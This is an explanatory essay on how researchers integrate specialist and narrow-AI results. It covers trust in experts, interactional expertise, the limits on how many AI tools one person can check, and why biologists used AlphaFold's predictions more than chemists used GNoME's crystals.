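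Training one person in two fields avoids the need to coordinate two specialists. Becker and Murphy note that joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, because a medical degree takes a much bigger investment than a law degree. An integrator who can't train fully in every field has to work with less training.

### Trusting results you can't check

Taking a specialist's word requires the least work from an integrator. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this can be rational. You can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence yourself, if you have good reason to believe that someone else has it.

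Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then examined millions of photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. They were all experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

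Hardwig describes the general pattern as a chain. One researcher establishes m and another establishes n. A third takes m on trust and knows that o follows from it. A fourth takes n and o on trust and knows that together they imply p. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig says we must either accept that people can know things second-hand or say that only the group knows p.

The fourth researcher, the integrator, only needs to understand how n and o bear on p and to have good reason to trust the people who supplied n and o. Similarly, you can calculate a drug's safety margin by dividing one concentration by another without knowing the methods used to predict them.

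Combining knowledge across disciplines and institutions lets errors pass through unnoticed. Suppose a conclusion rests on four claims: two premises and two steps of reasoning. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is an 81% chance that all four are. With ten such claims, the chance falls to 60%.

Hardwig doesn't think outsiders can do much about this. They can ask a second expert, but then they depend on that expert too. They can raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether an objection is any good. He makes an exception for signs of bias or bad faith, which an outsider may be able to spot.

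### Knowing enough to ask

Interactional expertise is a middle option between trusting specialists and becoming one. Collins and Evans (2002) named it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. A person who has it is fluent enough in a field's language to discuss the work with its specialists, but can't do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that people acquire it by spending a long time talking with specialists, and that classroom teaching isn't a substitute.

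Collins, a sociologist, learned to talk about gravitational waves this way. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect the waves with lasers. Barish was confident that no unknown source of noise would stop the planned 4-kilometre detectors from reaching their target. He said a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, and the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed.

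Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, which the larger detectors would need to have enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, but he considered this a technical problem that hard work would solve, not a threat to the basic design. LIGO later detected gravitational waves.

The question exposed an assumption Barish had made in applying a result from one machine to another. *Expertise Revisited I* reproduces part of the transcript, in which Collins challenges readers to work out what he should ask before they read on. He wanted them to notice that a clear explanation can make you feel you understand a science when you don't. He also accepted that winning a point gave him no right to overrule Barish, who had to take responsibility for the decision, and on this he agrees with Hardwig.

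Interactional expertise also includes knowing which publications specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Other researchers in the field ignored it. Neither an outsider who found the paper in a literature search nor a program could have learned this from the text alone.

Collins and Evans conjecture that the best interactional experts, who learn a field through talk alone, could match specialists in any test that uses only language. In *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) answered eight technical questions from a physicist in the field. His marks compared well with those of gravitational-wave physicists and were markedly better than those of other physicists and sociologists. But this result comes from one person, who helped invent the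 idea of interactional expertise and had been following the field since 1972. He had passed an earlier test, which excluded mathematical questions, after nearly a decade of deep immersion.

Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) argue in *Trading zones revisited* that when the specialists on a project don't understand each other's work, the person managing it needs at least interactional expertise in every discipline. At a decade per discipline, four disciplines would take 40 years. Even at two years each, which is closer to what most sociologists spend on fieldwork, they would take eight. Collins and colleagues admit that such a manager would need remarkable abilities, and they are pessimistic about projects that depend on one.

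Teams can divide this learning among ambassadors. Before they first detected gravitational waves, physicists sent some of their team members to spend time with astronomers, who would have to point their telescopes quickly at the source of any possible signal. The ambassadors could then tell their colleagues how astronomers would react to a proposal. Each ambassador had to learn only one other field, though someone still had to understand how the whole project fitted together.

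At the other extreme, a team can buy what Collins and colleagues call deliverables. Someone hired to install a seismometer near a detector doesn't need to know what the detector is for, as long as the readings come out in the right form. This works only if the team can say exactly what it needs. Collins and colleagues once hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments, and expected the firm to adapt as it came to understand them. But the firm would do only what they had specified in advance, unless they paid extra. They ended up employing their own programmer, who became part of the research team.

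A narrow AI tool is much more like the seismometer installer than the programmer. It supplies a prediction in a set format, and its users have to understand what the prediction is for. Trusting the results may be enough when users already know how they fit together, as with the safety margin. But an integrator who applies a result under new conditions, as Barish did, needs to know enough about how specialists obtained it to see what might have changed.

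### What happens in real projects

In *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2003) studied 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more disciplines did no worse than those with fewer, though we'd expect them to if translation between fields is so difficult. But projects with lead researchers from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes.

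Researchers tend to choose partners they can talk to, and projects that made no sense to reviewers probably never got funding. The projects in the study may therefore have been the ones whose members could most easily understand each other, so the study doesn't prove that crossing disciplines is easy. Projects that spanned several universities may also have been more ambitious, so distance may not be the only reason for their problems.

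*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) is a larger study, covering 491 projects. Projects that did more to coordinate their work had better outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators mattered most. Well-run projects probably do more of both, so these correlations may partly reflect good management in general.

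Individual researchers who cross disciplines also seem to publish less. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* cites earlier research by Leahey, Beckman and Stanko that associates interdisciplinary work with more citations but fewer publications. Each paper may have taken more effort, or journals may have been slower to accept them. Some scientists may instead have chosen bigger projects.

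In the same article's new data on 959 researchers, those with one standard deviation more experience in a paper's subfield scored about 8% higher on field-adjusted citations. Greater breadth was associated with a 1.8% increase, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 5% decrease to a 9% increase. Researchers who become broad enough to integrate other people's work may therefore get little recognition for it, although citations to a single paper don't capture everything an integrator contributes.

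Funding may discourage unusual combinations too. Sobkowicz cites a field experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel grant proposals. In Sobkowicz's own simulation, competition for grants drove research towards mediocrity unless reviewers were unusually tolerant of proposals unlike their own work.

Novel projects don't necessarily cross disciplines, and they may deserve lower scores if they fail more often. It's hard to find out whether they do. Sobkowicz argues that final reports describe almost all grants as successful because researchers, universities and funders all have an interest in declaring success.

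### Which costs could reform remove?

Some difficulties come from the subjects themselves. The gravitational-wave physicists had to decide how strong a possible signal should be before they alerted astronomers. A lower threshold would miss fewer real events but waste more telescope time on false alarms. One of the physicists said that astronomers wanted more alerts. Reorganizing university departments wouldn't settle how many false alarms are worth tolerating. Agreeing on what counts as success also takes work, and Boix Mansilla et al. describe members of interdisciplinary projects developing shared rules and objectives as they go.

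Other obstacles come from rules that people could change. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), a set of slides, lists differences between institutions that might make collaboration harder, including which journals count as the best, how much credit goes to the first author, whether promotion rewards interdisciplinary work, and when people teach. An economist who needs papers in economics journals to get promoted and a biologist who needs them in biology journals may struggle to agree on where to publish joint work, even if they understand each other perfectly.

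The slides treat distance separately from these institutional differences. People who work far apart have fewer informal conversations and more delays and misunderstandings, whatever their subjects or promotion rules. The 2003 study counted universities, so its results can't separate the difficulty caused by distance from the difficulty caused by the universities' rules.

The two kinds of cost are sometimes hard to separate. A journal that accepts only one discipline's methods may be protecting its territory, but it may also have no reviewers who could judge anything else. Changing its policy wouldn't give reviewers the expertise they lack. The costs that come from the subjects themselves aren't necessarily permanent either. Collins and colleagues report that physicists and astronomers have begun to merge into one community since the first detection of gravitational waves, and they expect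 the problem of translation to disappear. Getting this far took years of shared work and a major discovery, which no university can bring about by changing its rules.

Distance is the easiest of these problems to address. In the 2003 study, projects that brought their researchers together in person suffered somewhat less from being spread over several universities. A journal abstract reprinted in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* describes the improvement as slight. The projects weren't randomly assigned to hold meetings, so the improvement may be partly due to better managers, who might be more likely to arrange them. Even a small reduction in coordination is worthwhile when it takes up so much of a team's effort. For the team of four in the earlier example, spending 10% less effort on coordination would raise each person's net output by 10%, from 12 to 13.2.

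## How many AI specialists one person can direct

Replacing human specialists with narrow AI tools removes some of the effort of coordinating people, but someone still has to direct the tools and interpret their results. How many tools one person can handle depends on which parts of this work grow with the number of results.

### The steps of integration

| Step | What the integrator needs to know | When it takes time |
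|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool and the question | What the project needs, and what each tool does reliably | Once per question |
| Translate between tools | What each tool's output means and what the next tool assumes about it | Once per connection, and again when a tool or its use changes |
| Check each result | Enough of the specialty to spot a bad result, or a way to test it | For every result |
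| Reconcile conflicts | How each tool reached its result, and where it tends to fail | For every conflict |
| Decide | What the project is for, and which costs and risks are acceptable | Once per decision |

Translating between tools' outputs can go wrong even when the units match. Suppose one tool predicts the concentration at which a drug blocks a heart channel, and another predicts the drug's concentration in the blood. The first figure includes only unbound drug molecules, while the second also includes those bound to proteins. If 95% of the drug is bound, the second figure is 20 times too high for the comparison. A person who doesn't know about protein binding may never notice the error, which someone who does could correct in a minute.

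Checking a result may take less knowledge than producing it, but it still takes some. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe a new kind of expert who judges and takes responsibility for work they may not be able to do themselves. Making decisions also requires authority. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that an AI agent might predict a decision's consequences better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make that decision, because the project's owners answer for the costs and risks.

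When an agent runs several tools by itself, the timing of this human work changes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that someone still has to set limits on the agent's authority beforehand, then check the result and repair any damage afterwards.

Faster tools produce more results to check and more conflicts to reconcile, but they don't make a project's final decision take longer. Checking and reconciling are therefore the steps most likely to limit how many AI specialists one person can direct.

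### Workers who ask when they are stuck

The economist Luis Garicano studied a similar problem in companies. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), he showed why it makes sense for production workers to learn to handle common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, so that the specialists don't spend time on routine work.

Suppose each of N workers attempts *a* tasks per period and solves a share z of them alone. The worker takes the rest to an expert, who spends a fraction h of the period on each question. The expert's time runs out when N × a × (1 − z) × h reaches 1, so the span is

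N = 1 / (a × h × (1 − z))

Suppose each worker attempts one task per period, solves 90% of tasks alone, and asks an expert about the rest. If each question takes a tenth of the expert's period, the expert's span is 100 workers, because their ten questions fill the expert's time.

If the workers become ten times faster, the span falls to 10. The expert still supports 100 tasks per period, because ten fast workers attempt as many as 100 slow ones. Fewer workers are needed, but output doesn't rise once the expert has no time left. To direct 100 fast workers, the expert would need them to solve 99% of tasks alone. Even that might not be enough, because the remaining questions would probably be the hardest. If each took twice as long to answer, the span would be only 50.

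According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody continuously monitors the company's robotaxis. The driving software requests help when it needs it, and a remote assistant gives advice that the software can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 cars each. If every car were on the road, each could get an average of at most 1.4 minutes of help per hour. We can't tell whether the cars rarely need help or need it often but briefly. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo and six other companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants intervene.

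This arrangement broke down on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests caused a backlog. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the breakdown an "operational management failure" and said it was apparently not a fault in the cars' software.

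The formula leaves out this danger because it assumes the expert can be busy all the time. If questions arrive at random and each takes exactly a tenth of a period, the average wait for an expert with 50 workers is 0.05 periods. With 90 workers it is 0.45 periods, and with 100 the queue keeps growing. Waits are even longer if many questions arrive together because they have the same cause, as in the power cut. The same could happen in a laboratory if a project moved to an unfamiliar type of molecule and all its prediction tools reported low confidence at once.

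### When every output needs a check

Garicano's workers recognize the problems they can't solve. Many AI tools can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so the expert can't simply wait for questions. If the expert has to check every output, and each check takes a fraction v of a period, the span becomes

N = 1 / (a × v)

This table uses the earlier values, with each check taking a twentieth of a period.

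| | Workers ask when stuck | Every output needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| One task per period, 90% solved alone | 100 | 20 |
| Ten tasks per period, 90% solved alone | 10 | 2 |
| Ten tasks per period, 99% solved alone | 100 | 2 |

The success rate doesn't affect the last column, because the expert has to check every output, including the correct ones. In practice, errors also take time to fix, which lowers the span slightly. If each fix takes a tenth of a period, the span of 20 falls to about 17. However accurate the tools become, the span can't exceed 20 for slow tools or 2 for fast ones as long as every output needs the same check.

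Most real tools probably fall between these two cases. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 outputs and flags 15 outputs as doubtful, including 8 of the errors. If the expert looks only at those 15, and each takes as long as a question, the span for slow tools is 67, but two errors in every 100 outputs get through. These errors add up when a conclusion depends on many unchecked results.

Checks don't catch everything either. In three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) found that people who read a detailed record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Their idea of a correct answer could also change, which makes it harder to say how long a proper check takes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the number of agents a person can oversee depends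 on the goal, the field and how reliable the work has to be, so a number that works in one laboratory may not suit another.

Greater accuracy can make checking harder, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that as AI becomes more accurate, it costs more to pay supervisors enough to stay vigilant. In another of the paper's examples, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

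### AI as the worker or the expert

An AI system can also be the expert that workers turn to for help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses Garicano's theory to model an economy in which AI can be either a worker or an expert. In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve alone, while all AI agents can solve the same share. A firm can have one person or agent working independently, or several workers with one expert above them. Ide and Talamàs measure computing power in human working time, so an AI system that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten agents.

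The effects depend on how many problems the AI can solve. If it can solve about as many as the previous human workers, it takes over routine work, and some of those workers become experts who help others. The most knowledgeable people switch to supervising AI. The remaining human workers must then rely on less knowledgeable experts, so they become less productive. If the AI can solve as many problems as the previous human experts, it can help the least knowledgeable workers, and some of those experts move into routine work.

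The best experts can benefit from AI while directing fewer workers. In one of Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, each question takes half of an expert's period, and the AI can solve 42.5% of problems. Their equations then give these results for the most knowledgeable person:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems each worker solves alone | 76% | 42.5% |
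| Span | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of each worker | 0.81 | 0.425 |
| Expert's income | 1.58 | 2.00 |

Costs and income are measured in solved problems. AI workers need more help than the best human workers did, so the expert can direct fewer of them, but they are cheap enough to make up for it.

People's total income from work also rises when AI can work independently, although anyone who can solve exactly as many problems as the AI earns less. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most. The most knowledgeable people benefit more from independent AI. Total output is also higher with independent AI, because restricting AI to advice leaves some computing power idle.

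These results rest on assumptions that may not hold for research. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is so plentiful that human time is the limiting factor, so their model can't be used to predict whether it will be. They also assume that AI workers ask for help with every problem they can't solve, so no one needs to check every output.

They also rank all knowledge on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything a less knowledgeable worker can. Integration often doesn't fit that assumption. A medicinal chemist who uses AlphaFold needs to know how a structure affects the choice of molecule, but doesn't need to predict structures better than AlphaFold does.

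The model also assumes that problems are independent. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to move particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Research results can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose an integrator has to compare the results of every pair of tools each period and has time for 100 comparisons. The number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2, so 14 tools require 91 comparisons and 15 require 105. One person could therefore handle at most 14 tools, even if none of them made a mistake that needed correcting.

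### What can raise the limit

In the earlier example, fast tools that reliably flagged their own failures would raise the span from 2 to 10, or to 100 if they also solved 99% of tasks alone. But a warning that an output may be inaccurate doesn't show whether the inaccuracy matters. The Insilico team had to work that out for itself with the tail of CDK20. A tool's warnings may also be least reliable on unfamiliar problems, which are common at the frontier of knowledge.

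Another option is to make checks faster. If a check took a tenth as long, one person could direct 20 fast tools instead of 2. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people adopted AI first for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. They expect human checking to become the binding constraint on economic growth as agents take on longer tasks, but this is a theoretical prediction. In drug research, though, the only convincing check may be a slow experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only an agent's output won't reliably reveal its errors, so people may need to supervise the agent while it works.

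Using a second AI system to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 10 in every 100 outputs are wrong, and the second system normally catches 90% of errors, which would leave one. If half of the 10 errors came from a gap in training that both systems shared, five or six would remain. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots could create false confidence. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that because a person is accountable for the result, someone eventually has to check the AI checker too.

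Sampling saves time without relying on another AI system. Checking a random tenth of outputs would also raise the span for fast tools from 2 to 20, but if 10 out of 100 outputs were wrong, the expert would catch only one of them on average. Sampling is better for estimating how often a tool fails than for catching individual errors. If 100 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, as long as the tool keeps working on similar problems. Even that rate may be too high if a single error could ruin the project.

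People can instead concentrate on the results that matter most. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends paying closest attention when uncertainty is high, when an action would be hard to reverse, or when it would affect other people. A drug team might check most carefully just before it pays to have molecules made. This works only if the team can see which steps were important, and a short summary of an agent's work can hide the step that decided the outcome.

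Standard interfaces reduce the work of translating between tools. Connecting every pair of ten tools takes 45 translations, but connecting each tool to a common format takes only ten. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) compare such interfaces to contracts, which let people rely on agreed inputs and outputs without understanding what happens inside. They warn that these arrangements are "leaky", because hidden details can cause failures that only someone who understands the underlying system can fix. A common format for drug concentrations would prevent the protein-binding mistake only if its designers had thought to make it record whether each figure included bound molecules.

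Agreed rules could also reduce checking. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* proposes that people approve a small number of decisions and contracts, and that software check each change against them. People would have far less to judge, but they would need to know in advance what a correct result looks like, which is often impossible at the frontier of knowledge.

Layers of human managers make much better use of scarce expertise, but they don't increase the number of tools per person. Suppose 1,000 slow tools flag their failures and send 100 questions per period, enough to occupy ten people. If those ten can answer 90% of the questions, one top expert can handle the other ten. That makes 11 people for 1,000 tools, and only one of them has to be a top expert. Each person covers about 91 tools, slightly fewer than the 100 that a top expert could handle alone. Layers help less when every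 output needs a check, because 1,000 fast tools would need 500 people just to check them. Managers also bring back the work of coordinating people, and if two groups' results conflict, perhaps only someone above both will notice.

The top layer also needs people with enough experience to answer the hardest questions. Catalini and colleagues argue that people gain this experience through the routine work that AI is taking over, so automating junior jobs could eventually leave too few people able to check AI. Rousse and Scapini share this concern and suggest apprenticeships in which novices use AI under human mentors, so that the tools help them develop judgment instead of letting them skip the experience that judgment requires.

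## What scientists did with the predictions of narrow AI tools

Nobody has looked at most of the more than 200 million predicted protein structures in DeepMind's public AlphaFold database. Examining them all at one a minute, day and night, would take one person about 380 years. In 2023 DeepMind announced that GNoME, a program that searches for stable crystals, had found hundreds of thousands of them. Biologists have used AlphaFold's predictions widely, while chemists questioned whether GNoME's crystals were new or useful. This difference helps to distinguish a shortage of human understanding from a shortage of laboratory capacity.

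### What AlphaFold gives a biologist

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold's main input is the order of the amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. The program compares this sequence with related ones from other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, and many such clues narrow the possible shapes.

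AlphaFold outputs a three-dimensional structure with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low. A very low score often marks a stretch with no fixed shape, so no single prediction could be right. AlphaFold also estimates how well it has placed different parts relative to each other, because it can predict each half of a protein accurately without reliably predicting the angle between them.

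Biologists had good reasons to take the predictions seriously. Since 1994, an independent competition has asked research groups to predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its second version scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges considered as good as an experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) also cites several studies in which AlphaFold's confidence scores closely tracked its accuracy on structures it hadn't seen in training.

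AlphaFold's confidence scores don't cover everything a user might need to know. According to ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), AlphaFold tends to predict one dominant shape even for proteins that switch between several, and it ignores experimental conditions that can change the shape. A drug designer could therefore have a high-scoring structure that differs from the protein's shape in the body.

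### More research on neglected proteins, but no sign of more drugs

DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, including almost all human proteins, and extended the database to nearly every known protein a year later. By 2026, more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries had used it, according to *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay by a Google executive. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) reports a lag of one to two years between AlphaFold's first publication in January 2020 and its wide use in papers. But the number of papers began to rise around September 2021, two months after the database opened, so the lag may have been due more to scientists waiting for a better version than to difficulty using the tool.

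Hill and Stein found no noticeable decline in structural biologists' experiments after free predictions became available, even though determining a single structure by experiment can take months or years and cost about $100,000. They examined 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, between 2017 and early 2024. The number of papers reporting such experiments also held steady, including in leading journals.

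This could mean that the experiments are still necessary, or that experienced scientists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Lack of trust may be another reason. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of the claims made for AlphaFold, reports that only 6% of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed usually or always trust its results. But experiments can have quality problems too, so distrust of AlphaFold isn't necessarily a reason to rely on them alone. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* explains that researchers are more confident when an experiment and a prediction agree than they would be with either one alone.

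Structural biologists used AlphaFold to make their experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, for instance, researchers calculate a protein's shape from the pattern its crystals make when they scatter X-rays. The calculation is faster if they start from a template, which used to mean an experimental structure of a similar protein. Hill and Stein found a sharp rise in the use of template methods after AlphaFold, mostly for proteins with no similar known structure. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's 2021 release.

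To measure the effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein used a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for proteins with known structures and a great deal for the rest, so if AlphaFold mattered, research on the rest should have grown faster. It grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. The new papers on previously unsolved proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, so the faster growth is less likely to be a coincidence.

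This doesn't establish that biologists did more research overall. Suppose each group of proteins had 100 papers a year, and scientists moved nine papers' worth of effort from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones. The unsolved proteins would then have 109 papers and the solved ones 91, a relative rise of about 20% with no change in the total. Still, a shift towards neglected proteins is the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues associated with AI.

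Andrea Pauli's work on fertilization shows how a biologist could use one prediction among millions. She and her colleagues knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. They hypothesized that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognizes Bouncer, and their experiments supported the hypothesis. They didn't need to examine the other predicted structures, because they already had a question they could use to judge which ones might matter.

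Testing whether small molecules affect a particular protein is an early step in finding a drug. Hill and Stein found no increase in these tests for proteins with previously unsolved structures in the three years after AlphaFold's release. The estimates are noisy, and companies don't publish much of this work, so the data could miss a real increase. Insilico's CDK20 project did use a predicted structure, but a single project has little effect on an average.

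A structure is also of limited use until biologists know that blocking the protein would help patients. Researchers had shown that HIV couldn't reproduce without an enzyme called protease, which gave others a reason to determine its structure. They did so in 1989, and regulators approved a drug designed to fit the enzyme in 1995. For many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold has newly predicted, nobody has done similar work to show that blocking them would help patients.

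### GNoME's crystals

GNoME predicts whether a crystal would be stable. Amil Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). The program generated candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicted the energy of each one. Quantum-mechanical calculations checked the promising candidates, and the results went back into the network's training. The test of stability was

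energy above the hull = energy of the crystal − energy of the best alternative

The best alternative to a crystal is the lowest-energy combination of other compounds that uses the same elements in the same proportions. If the crystal has more energy than that combination, it could lower its energy by breaking up into those compounds. Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. About 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other.

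Other researchers had already independently made 736 of the crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable, or about one in 500. These matches are evidence that the predictions can be right, but not that scientists used them, because the chemists who made those crystals hadn't been following GNoME's suggestions.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many were trivial adaptations of known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They also objected to calling the compounds materials before anyone had shown that they had a use. Still, they considered the method promising and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they hadn't found any.

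Their complaint about usefulness applies more to DeepMind's announcement than to GNoME itself, which only predicted stability. But it also shows that two experts with decades of experience couldn't find a valuable material by looking through the list, even if the list contains one.

Making the crystals faster doesn't fully solve this problem either. At Berkeley, a robotic laboratory called A-Lab attempted 58 predicted compounds in 17 days, and its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of them. At that rate, attempting all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals would take about 300 years. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was a new material. The automated analysis of X-ray patterns had made mistakes, so it took crystallographers to work out what the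 robots had made. The predictions also assumed that each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, but elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds with shared positions.

MIT has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a November 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a student at MIT, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The preprint had seemed to show that AI greatly increased the discovery of materials in a company laboratory.

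### Why biologists had more use for the predictions

Most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted exist in nature, and many biologists were already studying one when its structure appeared. The structure answered a question they had or removed an obstacle to answering it. GNoME was designed to find new crystals, so hardly anyone was already interested in a particular one. Materials chemists usually want a substance that does something, such as conduct lithium ions in a battery, and the stability that GNoME predicts is only one of the things they need to know.

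The measures of confidence also differ in what users can do with them. AlphaFold's scores show which parts of a structure to rely on. GNoME's energies don't give the odds that a chemist can make the crystal, and the calculations behind them leave out heat and disorder. A crystal can also last without being the most stable form of a material. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly to matter in practice.

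Testing a prediction also often takes less work in biology. A biologist who suspects from a predicted structure that two proteins touch at a certain point can change an amino acid there and see whether they still bind, which is usually much less work than determining the structure. A chemist with a predicted crystal has to find a recipe for it, check what came out of the furnace, and then measure its properties.

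Comparing two tools can't show which of these differences mattered most. AlphaFold also had a head start of more than two years and learned from about 130,000 experimental structures that biologists had collected over half a century.

### When better predictions make testing the bottleneck

Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of their four stages of research to get the productivity of the whole:

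research productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

In this formula, a tenfold improvement in design makes research ten times as productive, however slow testing is. That can be true if the improvement makes each test more likely to succeed, but not if it only adds to the designs waiting to be tested.

*Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, models this in more detail. In the model, researchers use AI to rank a huge number of candidates by their chance of success. They test the most promising first, and stop when one works or when the next isn't worth the expense. If a success is worth $1 million and each test costs $20,000, the next candidate is worth testing if its chance of success is above 2%. If a test costs $1,000, any chance above 0.1% is enough. The less a test costs, the less accurate the predictions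 have to be to be useful.

Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about AI in research, describes a hypothetical group that used to propose 10 candidates a month and could test 8. With AI, it proposes 100 but can test only 10. The table adds invented success rates to this example.

| | Candidates per month | Tests per month | Share of tests that succeed | Successes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
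| Before AI | 10 | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| More candidates, tested at random | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| More candidates, ranked fairly well | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| More candidates, ranked perfectly | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

In all three cases with AI, 90 candidates are left over each month. A better ranking could raise the group's output tenfold without any new equipment if it now picks at random, but better predictions can't improve the results of its ten tests if the ranking is already perfect. A backlog of untested candidates is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory needs more capacity, because the same backlog could come from not knowing which candidates to test.

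Better ranking can also make extra testing capacity more valuable. Ten more tests a month would find one more success on average if candidates were tested at random. With the fairly good ranking, those tests might find two or three of the five good candidates that remain among the 90. Agrawal and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that the benefits of AI may not appear without substantial investment in testing.

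### Where scientists say AI has helped

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a broader study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Gemini users mostly wanted help with work done at a computer. According to Sina, about 42% of their research use was for analysing data and building models, followed by writing. The specialized models made predictions within particular fields, so the two kinds of AI did largely different jobs.

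About three-quarters of the scientists said that AI saved them time, an average of nearly seven hours a week. But Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's figure that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output.

Physical work changed much less. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. When asked what limited them most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer, rising to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. AI can help a little by giving people more time for laboratory work. Sina reports that scientists put about a fifth of the time they saved into experiments and data collection. That is less than an hour and a half a week, compared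 with the nearly eight hours researchers in many fields already spent on this work.

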